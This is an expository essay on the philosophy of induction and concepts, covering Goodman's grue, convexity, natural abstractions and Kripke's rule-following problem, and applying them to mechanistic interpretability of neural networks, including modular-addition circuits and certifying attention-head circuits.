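The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a more specific test in 1990. He represented things as points in a space whose dimensions are the ways they can vary. For colours, these are hue, saturation and brightness. A region of the space is convex if it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. Gärdenfors suggested that natural properties correspond to convex regions.

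Suppose we arrange ten shades in order of hue, from yellow (1) to blue (10). A child learns that "green" applies to shades 4 and 6 but not to 2 or 9. The other six shades are unlabelled, so $2^6 = 64$ sets of shades fit what the child has learned. Only six of these sets are convex, meaning that they form an unbroken stretch, and they start at 3 or 4 and end at 6, 7 or 8. All six include shade 5 and exclude 1 and 10, so convexity settles those three shades but leaves 3, 7 and 8 open. The pupil with the dax tiles had no such constraint, so the sets that fit were tied on every unlabelled tile.

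Grue fails the test if the dimensions are colour and date of first observation. A stone that reflects green light (540 nanometres) and is first observed four years before t is grue, and so is one that reflects blue light (470 nanometres) and is first observed four years after t. A stone halfway between them reflects blue-green light (505 nanometres) and is first observed at t. It isn't blue, so it isn't grue. Green passes because any stone between two green ones is also green, whatever the dates.

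But whether a region is convex depends on how we arrange the points. If we swapped shades 5 and 10 in the row, the same labels would lead the child to include the bluest shade and exclude the middle green. A grue speaker can similarly replace the dimension "green to blue" with "grue to bleen", which makes grue convex and green not. To justify preferring our dimensions, we have to appeal to human perception or to science, which raises the questions about Quine's answer again.

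Some philosophers also doubt that ordinary concepts are convex. José Hernández-Conde argued against the requirement in 2017, and Corina Strössner has questioned how well the approach handles concepts that combine several kinds of quality, such as the colour, shape and taste of an apple.

### What people can measure directly

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's new riddle of induction*, argues that convexity is both too weak and too strong as a test of which concepts to project. A theory can use only convex properties and still consist of a crude law with a long list of exceptions, so the test is too weak. It is too strong because science also needs concepts that nobody can measure, such as the wave function of a quark, and any choice of distances for these would be arbitrary. Scorzato therefore requires convexity only for the results of direct measurements.

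A direct measurement gives a central value and a margin of error, which define one convex region. For example, a single thermometer reading can show that a room is at 20 ± 1 degrees, but not that it is at "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1 degrees". A calculation from other measurements might give a result of the second kind.

Suppose a jeweller is the first person to examine an emerald, very close to time t. She measures its colour as 540 ± 5 nanometres, and her clock is accurate to within a minute. Plotted by colour and time, her result is a single rectangle. Translating it into grue and bleen splits the rectangle in two, because the stone is grue if she looked just before t and bleen if she looked just after. A direct measurement can't give a split result, so she must have worked out whether the stone was grue from its colour and the time. A grue speaker could insist the measurement was direct and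 report one large region covering both possibilities, but that report would be less accurate.

Scorzato uses this difference to repair the idea of simplicity. The complexity of a theory $M$ is

$$C(M)=\min_{M'\equiv M}\ \text{length}\,[P(M')]$$

where $P(M')$ is the list of assumptions in a formulation $M'$ of the theory. We take the shortest formulation in any language, but only from those that are logically equivalent to $M$ and let us measure the same things with the same precision. The assumptions must also include the quantities that the theory treats as directly measurable. Lewis's trick of writing a whole theory as "everything is F" then generally fails, because we can't measure F directly with the required precision. The grue theory comes out longer than the green one because it has to define grue in terms of colour and time.

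Scorzato illustrates the practical side with a satirical conspiracy theory that the German city of Bielefeld does not exist and everyone who claims to have lived there is lying. Believers could shorten their theory with a new word for "people, except those who say they have lived in Bielefeld". But if this word replaced "people" throughout science, researchers would have to ask about Bielefeld in every survey to avoid losing accuracy. Grue has the same drawback long after t, because nobody can tell whether a green emerald is grue or bleen unless someone recorded when it was first seen.

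Scorzato's argument seems weakest where it relies on the instruments we have. Thorn and Schurz imagine Tamara, who has a sensor that registers whether things are grue. Near t, her readings form a single region when described in terms of grue and time, but they split when she translates them into green and blue. Scorzato can answer that a device for detecting grue must contain a colour detector and something else. That is true of any device we know how to build, but it is another generalization that people have checked only before t.

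Scorzato wouldn't count this as a failure. Scorzato's aim is to identify the assumptions scientists make when they choose between theories, not to prove that their choices will turn out well. Scorzato regards the latter as Hume's problem and doesn't expect anyone to solve it. The proposal serves this aim better than entrenchment does, because it also applies to new concepts.

### Would other learners find the same concepts?

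If the world favours some concepts, learners who have never met should often arrive at the same ones. Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne give an example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats: any intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe are much more likely to have a word for triangles than a word for figures with three to five sides whose longest side is at most one and a half times as long as the shortest.

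John Wentworth, a researcher in AI safety, calls a broader version of this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that many kinds of learner, human or artificial, will converge on similar high-level concepts, because the same summaries of the world are useful to all of them. In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell published a formal version based on latent variables, which a learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe.

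Suppose two boxes each contain a thousand emeralds from one mine. Let $X_1$ be the colour readings from the first box and $X_2$ those from the second, and let the latent variable $\Lambda$ be the typical colour of the mine's emeralds. It counts as a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Once we know $\Lambda$, the readings from one box tell us nothing more about the other, so $P(X_1,X_2\mid\Lambda)=P(X_1\mid\Lambda)\,P(X_2\mid\Lambda)$.
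- We can work out $\Lambda$ from either box alone.

Suppose another learner explains the same readings with a different natural latent, $\Lambda'$. Since either box is enough to work out $\Lambda'$, there are functions $f$ and $g$ such that $\Lambda'=f(X_1)=g(X_2)$. When $\Lambda$ is fixed, the two boxes are independent, so $f(X_1)$ and $g(X_2)$ are independent too. But they are also always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Each value of $\Lambda$ therefore determines the value of $\Lambda'$. The same argument works in the other direction, so each learner's concept can be translated into the other's. If the conditions hold only approximately, the translation is approximate too.

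The theorem assumes that the two learners already agree on the probability of every possible set of readings. If the second box stays closed until after t, a person who expects grue emeralds disagrees with us about what is in it. The miner therefore can't use the theorem to decide what colour to expect. It addresses a different worry, that learners who make all the same predictions might still divide up the world so differently that neither could translate the other's concepts. It also doesn't guarantee that a natural latent exists for every subject, or that learners with different senses will observe the same $X_1$ and $X_2$.

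In a 2023 review of Wentworth's earlier work, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner complained that the theorems had little to do with how systems actually learn and had little experimental support. Some evidence has come from comparing networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues examined 78 image networks. For each picture in a set, they listed the other pictures that a network represented most similarly, then measured how much these lists overlapped between networks. Networks that performed well on more tasks tended to agree more with one another. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with image networks when the researchers matched captions to pictures. But the agreement between language and image networks reached only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

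Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported in 2026 that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. When they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, though different networks still tended to place the same items close together. Some of that remaining similarity may come from the training data, since many networks learn from similar collections of human text and photographs.

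McCoy and colleagues also found that copies of BERT can agree on ordinary inputs and still differ greatly on others. And the world may favour more than one of the candidate concepts. For example, "tree" and "thing that people would call a tree" are both useful categories for a model that predicts human writing.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Even if networks converge, they may not converge on human concepts. Buckner's argument starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network give a wrong answer. In a well-known case, researchers changed the pixels of a panda photograph so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and a network labelled the new picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

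Pictures designed to fool one network often fooled others too, and led them to the same wrong label. This was hard to explain if such errors came from accidental quirks in one network's training data, as many researchers thought. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found a possible explanation. They altered photographs until a network misclassified them, and then relabelled them with the network's wrong answers, so a picture that looked like a dog to people might now have the label "cat". A new network trained on these pictures alone classified unaltered photographs much better than chance. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. When the researchers removed patterns of this kind from the training pictures in another experiment, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate.

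Buckner concludes that a pattern may be projectible in Goodman's sense even if no human can perceive it. Such a pattern is unlike grue, which nobody has successfully used to predict anything that "green" would not predict. Quine's evolutionary story explains why people rely on the similarities they notice, but it doesn't show that other similarities would be worse for prediction. If Buckner is right, some concepts that people don't have are useful for prediction, and a network could learn one of them from examples that people meant to illustrate "cat".

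However, a pattern can be predictive without being a feature of the thing it predicts. Buckner compares such patterns to lens flares, which show where the light was in a photographed scene but owe much of their appearance to the camera. Buckner once had visual migraines only when cycling through one forest, where sunlight flickered between the trees. The jagged shapes were a perfect sign of that forest, but they came from Buckner's brain. Other patterns are real even though we can't perceive them. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in one another's feathers that are invisible to us.

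Buckner suggests telling the two apart by checking whether different methods find the same pattern, and whether intervening on it changes anything else. For example, medicine that stopped the migraines would not change the forest. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues ran the first kind of test. They found that the invisible patterns, which are useful to networks trained on labelled pictures, were much less useful to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of a picture. Patterns that people can recognise remained useful across these methods.

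This suggests that many of the invisible patterns are shortcuts tied to one kind of training, which weakens Buckner's main example but doesn't refute the general point. Buckner also mentions protein folding, where networks may succeed by using patterns spread across a whole chain of amino acids that nobody can take in at once.

### Planets where grue is an ordinary colour

Even humans might need different concepts if they lived somewhere else. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, imagines a planet with one large blue sun and several small green ones. The green suns are always visible, while the blue sun rises and sets. An emerald always looks green there, but a diamond reflects whatever light falls on it, so it looks blue while the blue sun is up and green after it sets.

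People on this planet would find a word for things that look the way diamonds do useful, and Armstrong has them call such things "grue". Whether something is grue in this sense depends on the time of day, not on when someone first observed it. They can often recognise a grue stone without looking at a clock or even at its colour, for example by testing its hardness. They have no use for "bleen", since hardly anything looks blue while the blue sun is down and green while it is up. On another planet, with a large green sun and small blue ones, people would find "bleen" useful and "grue" strange.

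We would call a diamond colourless or white, and scientists from all three planets could agree about how it reflects light. But our word and theirs don't apply to all the same things. If a visitor brings a red lamp, a diamond looks red in its light, while a turquoise, which reflects blue and green light but little red, looks dark. Both stones were grue under the planet's own suns, and the inhabitants' experience had given them no reason to separate the two. Their concept was natural where they lived, but they had never settled what it applied to in red light.

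The environment can also change while the laws of physics stay the same. Armstrong imagines a person or a powerful AI system that hides everything in boxes, smashes the clocks and installs bleen detectors everywhere. It would then be easy to tell whether a thing was bleen but hard to tell its colour. This would also affect Scorzato's test, which depends on what people can measure.

For a network, the environment is its training data. Suppose that in the pictures that led a network to apply "wolf" to snow, every wolf stood in snow and no other animal did. Let $X_1$ be the part of each picture that shows the animal, let $X_2$ be the background, and let $\Lambda$ record whether the picture shows a wolf in snow. We can work out $\Lambda$ from either part alone, and if the remaining details of the two parts are unrelated, $\Lambda$ meets both of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions. Within this set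 of pictures, the natural concept is a combination of "wolf" and "snow", rather than either one alone. Once we add huskies in snow and wolves on grass, we can no longer work out the background from the animal, and the combination stops being natural.

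## Does inspecting the mechanism pick out one concept?

An engineer who wants to know which concept a network has learned can collect its answers and also look at how it produces them. This may settle what the network will answer in cases she hasn't tried.

Suppose she has two adding machines that agree on every sum of two numbers below 57. She opens the first and finds a part that works through the columns from right to left. In each column it takes two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, writes down one digit and passes on a new carry. There are only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combinations, so she can check them all. If the part handles every combination correctly and nothing else affects the answer, the machine will add numbers of any length, because each column gets the right carry from the one before. In the second machine she finds a table of 3,249 answers and an instruction to print 5 for any sum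 that isn't in the table, so that machine computes quus.

Repeating the 3,249 sums would never have shown a difference between the machines. The 200 checks inside the first machine cover infinitely many sums, as long as nothing else affects the answer. That condition would fail if the machine contained a counter that stopped the carrying after the six-billionth column. But she can look for such a counter without entering a number six billion digits long.

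Sprevak (2008), in *Kripke's paradox and the Church-Turing thesis*, borrows a distinction from the logician Alonzo Church. A function can be a set of pairs of inputs and outputs, such as {(1, 1), (2, 4), (3, 9), …} for squaring, or it can be a method for finding the output, such as multiplying a number by itself. Different methods can give the same pairs. If we treat a concept as everything it applies to, it is a function in the first sense. So an engineer might learn which function a network computes and still have several ways to describe its method.

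### Addition on a clock face

Researchers have to work out a neural network's method from its weights, because its parts aren't labelled. They have done this in detail for small networks that learn modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 positions, 68 + 57 is 125 − 113 = 12. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, so a computer can quickly run the network on every input.

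Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on this task and worked out from the weights how they find the answer. The network places each number on a circle. For some whole number $k$, let $\omega = 2\pi k/113$. The number $a$ then sits at the angle $\omega a$, which the network represents by its cosine and sine. To combine two numbers, it uses the identity

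$$\cos(\omega(a+b))=\cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b)-\sin(\omega a)\sin(\omega b)$$

and a similar one for the sine. Finally, it gives each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is correct. If $k$ is 1, the answers on either side of the correct one score 0.998, so the margin is tiny. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of $k$. With a $k$ of 40, for example, the same two wrong answers score −0.61.

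Looking inside the network also revealed something that tests had missed. Early in training, the network memorised the sums it had seen and did badly on new ones. Much later, it suddenly became good at new sums, which researchers call grokking. Chughtai and colleagues (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, explain that the parts that carry out the general method had formed gradually before then. The memorised answers had been interfering with it, and the sudden improvement came as the network got rid of them. So for a while the network contained something like both of the engineer's adding machines, but anyone who judged it only by its answers to new sums would have thought it had learned just a table.

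However, networks that compute the same function may use different methods. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* cites a 2023 paper by Zhong and colleagues. They found that some networks trained on modular addition use the method just described, which they called the clock, while others use one they called the pizza. A pizza network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one straight line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. If the two numbers are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is close to the centre and the signal is weak, a problem the clock method doesn't have.

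*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clock and pizza networks share one abstract algorithm and differ only in their details. Chughtai and colleagues show that the trigonometric method matches, step for step, a more general method for combining operations such as rotations. So the number of algorithms depends on how much detail we count. It doesn't affect which function a network computes, since we can check the network's answers to all 12,769 sums.

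### Machines that break

In lectures in 1984, Kripke argued that no machine could supply the missing fact about what Jones means. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) explains the argument from a transcript. Kripke was criticising functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a person's mind, much as a step in a program can run on many kinds of computer. On one version of this view, Jones is adding if her brain carries out an adding program.

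A program is a list of instructions, so the sceptic can question the words in it just as he questioned "count". What a working machine does doesn't depend on how anyone reads its instructions, but Kripke pointed out that machines are finite. They also wear out. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can add numbers of any length column by column, because it has to remember only the carry, but it can't multiply numbers of any length, because longer numbers take more memory. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as a function that gives the product for numbers below some enormous N and zero otherwise. If N has more digits than any machine will ever read, every calculator fits nultiplication as well as it fits multiplication.

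Kripke mainly objects to the phrase "broke down" in the natural answer that a calculator would always give the product if it had enough memory and never broke down. Suppose an adding machine has a worn gear that never passes on the carry. The machine is broken if it is supposed to add, but if it is supposed to add without carrying, it works perfectly and a new gear would ruin it. Whether it malfunctions depends on which program it is supposed to carry out, and physics doesn't settle that. *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (Buechner, 2011) describes the resulting circle. We have to ignore a machine's breakdowns to find out which function it computes, but we have to know which function it computes to recognise a breakdown.

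With an ordinary machine, we can ask what its designer intended. Kripke's problem concerns a machine that "just fell from the sky", and he thought a human brain was in the same position unless somebody had designed it and told us what it was for. A trained network is between these two cases. Its engineers wanted it to add, so they can count a wrong answer as an error. But none of them chose the clock method or the pizza method, so their intentions don't determine whether the network is carrying out either one correctly.

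Other replies try to do without a designer. Chalmers, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that a physical system runs a particular program only if it is built so that it would go through the right steps from any of the program's states, not just from those that happen to occur. This is a good answer to the claim that a rock can count as running any program. But the machine with the worn gear meets this condition for adding without carrying and fails it for adding, so the account gives no reason to call the machine broken.

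*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses the teleosemantic proposal that a network's internal states get their functions from training. This proposal would allow for errors regardless of what anyone intended, but the training data are compatible with more than one function, as with snow and white sand.

Burgess wonders what Kripke would say to a defender of David Lewis's natural properties. The defender might compare the machine's limited behaviour to a diamond-cutter's taps, which split a stone along a plane that was already there. On this view, multiplication is one of the planes and nultiplication is not. Burgess finds this incredible but offers no argument against it.

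### When every input can be checked

Kripke's point about finite machines depends on there being inputs the machine can never handle. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, describes this as a problem about functions with infinitely many possible inputs, and holds that extending the standard account of computing slightly solves it without circularity. We don't need that extension for the network that adds on a clock face. It has 12,769 possible inputs and we can run all of them, so no rival function can agree with modular addition on the inputs we can reach and differ on the rest.

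A language model also has only finitely many possible inputs, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once. We can't run them all, but we can check its basic operations. Many networks store each number in 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. That makes about 4.3 billion possible pairs to multiply, and a computer can test every one. If we have a complete table for each basic operation and know how the network combines them, we can work out the output for any prompt, including prompts that nobody will ever run. Sprevak makes a similar point about algorithms in general. Once something settles the meaning of the basic terms, a sceptic can't still ask which algorithm a person who uses them is following.

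A chip might still break tomorrow, but that is Hume's worry about the future, not Kripke's about meaning. A network's weights and basic operations fix what it computes. So when the weights are known, *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* seems too pessimistic in warning that we may never know what computers are unless somebody solves Kripke's problem.

The problem of error remains even when we know the whole function. Suppose the clock-face network gets every sum right except 68 + 57, for which it answers 5 instead of 12. If we look inside and find that 5 and 12 receive almost the same score and rounding puts 5 ahead, we would probably call the answer a slip. If we find that some of the weights affect only this pair of numbers, it looks more like a built-in exception. But to call it a slip, we have to assume that the network is supposed to follow the trigonometric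 method.

We also have to decide what the machine's states stand for. Suppose an electronic gate's output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If high voltage stands for 1 and low for 0, the gate computes "and". If high stands for 0 and low for 1, the output is 1 whenever at least one input is 1, so the same gate computes "or". We can't determine which interpretation to use by testing the gate on all four combinations of input voltages.

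### One small network, thousands of explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how far researchers' usual criteria narrow down the possible explanations of how a network works. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria. Their main example was a network that computes XOR ("one or the other, but not both"), with two hidden layers of three neurons each between the input and the output.

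A simpler case, with two neurons, makes it easier to see how several explanations can fit. Suppose that one neuron's activation is the number of inputs that are 1, the other's is the number that are 0, and later parts of the network compute XOR from these two values:

| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

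We could treat any activation above 0 as "yes". The first neuron then stands for "at least one input is 1" and the second for "at least one input is 0", and the network outputs 1 if both hold. Or we could treat only an activation of 2 as "yes". Then the first neuron stands for "both inputs are 1" and the second for "both inputs are 0", and the network outputs 1 if neither holds. Both accounts describe every step correctly, but they label the neurons differently.

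Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations in two ways. In the first, they looked for circuits, the subsets of a network's components that might carry out a task. They tested every possible circuit in the XOR network by deleting everything else and checking whether what was left still computed XOR. Eighty-five did so perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each of these circuits' neurons as logic gates, so that each neuron's value followed from the values of the neurons feeding into it. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

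In the second search, they started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network where it might be running. To test each placement, they ran the network on one input, replaced some of its activations with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 placements that passed the test perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm.

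Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of readings found by the first search rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements found by the second rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

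The researchers knew every weight in these networks, so they weren't missing any facts about the mechanism. The numbers are large because the criteria are easy to satisfy. For example, showing that a circuit can compute XOR by itself doesn't show that the whole network relies on it. In another respect the numbers are too low, because the researchers did not count readings that differ only in swapping 0 and 1, as the two readings of the electronic gate do, although Kripke's sceptic would insist on counting them.

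Méloux and colleagues argue that preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem. They ask whether we should reject a completely different explanation just because it uses one more neuron. A stricter approach would require an explanation to account for the whole network, including why the parts outside the circuit make no difference.

We may not need a unique explanation. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or control a network can likewise use any explanation that lets her do so. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* questions the assumption that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without deciding that only one of these is the real level of explanation.

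This attitude is reasonable when the explanations predict the same output for every input, as they must for XOR, which has only four combinations of inputs. But two circuits in a language model might give the same outputs on the prompts researchers used to find them and different outputs on others, and then the choice between them affects what we should expect the model to do.

Different methods for finding circuits in language models give different results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied two automated methods to six tasks in five models. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits), the circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Disabling the circuit that this method found for a task reduced accuracy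 on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit did. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks, but few of the neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

### What an experiment can establish

We can ask whether a particular claim about a mechanism is true, instead of asking for a unique explanation. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out when an experiment can establish such a claim and how many trials it needs. A mechanism here is the rule that takes a system from one state to the next. A certificate is a procedure that runs trials and may at some point declare the claim true. If the claim is false, the probability of this declaration must be at most some small number $\alpha$, such as 5%.

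Let $\theta$ be the true mechanism and let $\theta'$ stand for any mechanism that would make the claim false. The experimenter has a list of permitted experiments, and she devotes a share $w_a$ of her trials to experiment $a$. Each mechanism gives the possible outcomes of that experiment certain probabilities, $P^a_\theta$ or $P^a_{\theta'}$. He and colleagues define

$$D^*(\theta)=\max_w\ \inf_{\theta'}\ \sum_a w_a\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(P^a_\theta\,\|\,P^a_{\theta'}\right)$$

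The KL term, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how strongly an average trial favours the true mechanism over the false one. It is zero if the two give the outcomes the same probabilities. "Inf" means that we consider the false mechanism that is hardest to distinguish from the true one, and "max" means that the experimenter divides her trials in the best possible way. So $D^*$ is the average evidence per trial against that false mechanism.

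If $D^*$ is greater than zero, a certificate that is sure to declare the true claim needs at least

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials on average, where the logarithm is the natural one. He and colleagues also describe a method whose cost gets close to this minimum as $\alpha$ becomes very small. If $D^*$ is zero, no certificate can declare the claim with a probability greater than $\alpha$, however many trials it runs.

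Suppose an engineer is testing whether a machine computes plus, and quus is the only alternative. If the engineer may only enter numbers below 57 and read the answers, a plus machine and a quus machine give the same result in every permitted experiment. Every KL term is zero, so $D^*$ is zero. More data can't help, because any procedure would declare "plus" equally often for both machines. A procedure that declares "plus" for a quus machine at most 5% of the time will also declare it for a real plus machine at most 5% of the time.

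Suppose she may also enter 68 + 57, but the display is faulty and swaps 125 and 5 in one reading out of ten. The KL term for this sum is $0.9\ln 9-0.1\ln 9$, or about 1.76. If she spends all her trials on this sum, $D^*$ is also 1.76, and the minimum average number of trials with an $\alpha$ of 5% is 3.00/1.76, or about 1.7. With a perfect display, one trial would be enough. If she were allowed to open the machine and look for the instruction to print 5, she could also settle the question without entering a large number.

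He and colleagues built two systems to compare. One was a network of four units connected in loops, and the other was a chain in which each unit passed a signal to the next. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, the two systems give each possible result with exactly the same probability, so $D^*$ is zero for any claim that is true of one and false of the other. Recording one unit in the middle gives average odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so after about four. But looking inside doesn't help if it leaves out the relevant part. When one unit went unrecorded, very different mechanisms could produce identical data.

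Under this theory, a sceptic can still choose a version of quus that differs from plus only on numbers that no permitted experiment can reach, either directly or by changing something inside the machine. $D^*$ is then zero again. Even a positive $D^*$ doesn't settle which of a machine's answers are mistakes, because the experiments measure only what the machine does.

### Ten training runs

He and colleagues applied the theory to circuits in language models. They studied attention heads, components of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another. In one task, Mary and John go to the store, and the prompt breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the model should continue with "Mary". In a matching prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer should be "John". They ran a model on the first prompt but replaced some heads' outputs at the last word with the same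 heads' outputs from the second. If the model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary", those heads had carried the answer. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the swap changed the answer in this way for more than 90% of the prompt pairs.

They examined ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model with 144 attention heads. The runs differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. At the end of training, all ten models were between 91% and 99% accurate on the task, but their circuits differed:

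| Smallest sufficient set found | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| One head | 2 |
| Two heads | 4 |
| Three heads | 3 |
| Five heads | 1 |

The best single head carried the answer for 99.4% of the prompts in one run but only 23.6% in another. The circuit could also change during training while accuracy stayed nearly constant. In the run the researchers followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards. Over the same period, the share of prompts for which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the smallest sufficient set grew from one head to five.

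Some of these differences are smaller than they look, because the size of a circuit depends on where we put the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, a head that works for 90.1% of prompts is sufficient by itself, but one that works for 89.9% has to be combined with others. Claims close to the threshold also take more trials to establish. If a set of heads has a true rate of 95%, $D^*$ is about 0.017, and certifying that the set works for more than 90% of prompts with an $\alpha$ of 5% takes at least 180 trials on average. If the true rate is 91%, it takes at least about 5,200.

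To check a claim about a circuit's success rate, researchers usually estimate the rate from a batch of prompts and accept the claim if the estimate is high enough. He and colleagues tested this procedure on six models of the GPT-2 family, using claims that overstated the success rate by half a percentage point. With 100 prompts, the procedure accepted these false claims 38% of the time, and with 2,000 prompts, 16% of the time. Their certificates accepted none of them in 3,600 attempts.

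They then tried the method on seven larger models, with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion weights. The tasks were the one with the names, recalling a country's capital, and answering multiple-choice questions. Each claim they tested was that some set of at most a given number of heads was sufficient. Before each test, they recorded the claim, the sets of heads that might support it and the number of trials they expected to need. They certified 220 of 223 claims. Each certification took between 32 and about 45,000 trials, and in 89% of them the number fell within the predicted range. For three related models that recalled capitals almost perfectly, they showed that the smallest sufficient set had exactly two heads in one and exactly three in the other two.

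These results don't conflict with those of Méloux and colleagues. The claim that some set of at most three heads is sufficient can be true even if dozens of such sets exist, and certifying it requires finding only one. Part of the reason He and colleagues could establish so many claims is that they didn't require the explanation to be unique.

The claims also apply only to particular populations of prompts. The researchers used a fixed set of 1,000 prompt pairs per task for the ten training runs, and drew new pairs from the same tasks for every trial on the larger models. A set of heads that carries the answer for 95% of such prompts might fail on a sentence about three people or one in another language, and the certificate would still be correct.

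Within these populations, a certified circuit can also leave open which concept the heads represent. In the example with Mary and John, the heads might carry the name "John" or the information that the answer is the second person mentioned. Both prompts mention Mary first and John second, so the replacement would make the model prefer "John" in either case. If all the permitted pairs are like this, $D^*$ is zero for the claim that the heads carry the name and not the position. An engineer who thinks of this alternative can add a different kind of pair. She could take the heads' outputs from "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is "John" but John comes first, and insert them into the original prompt. The model should still prefer "John" if the heads carry the name, but "Mary" if they carry the position.
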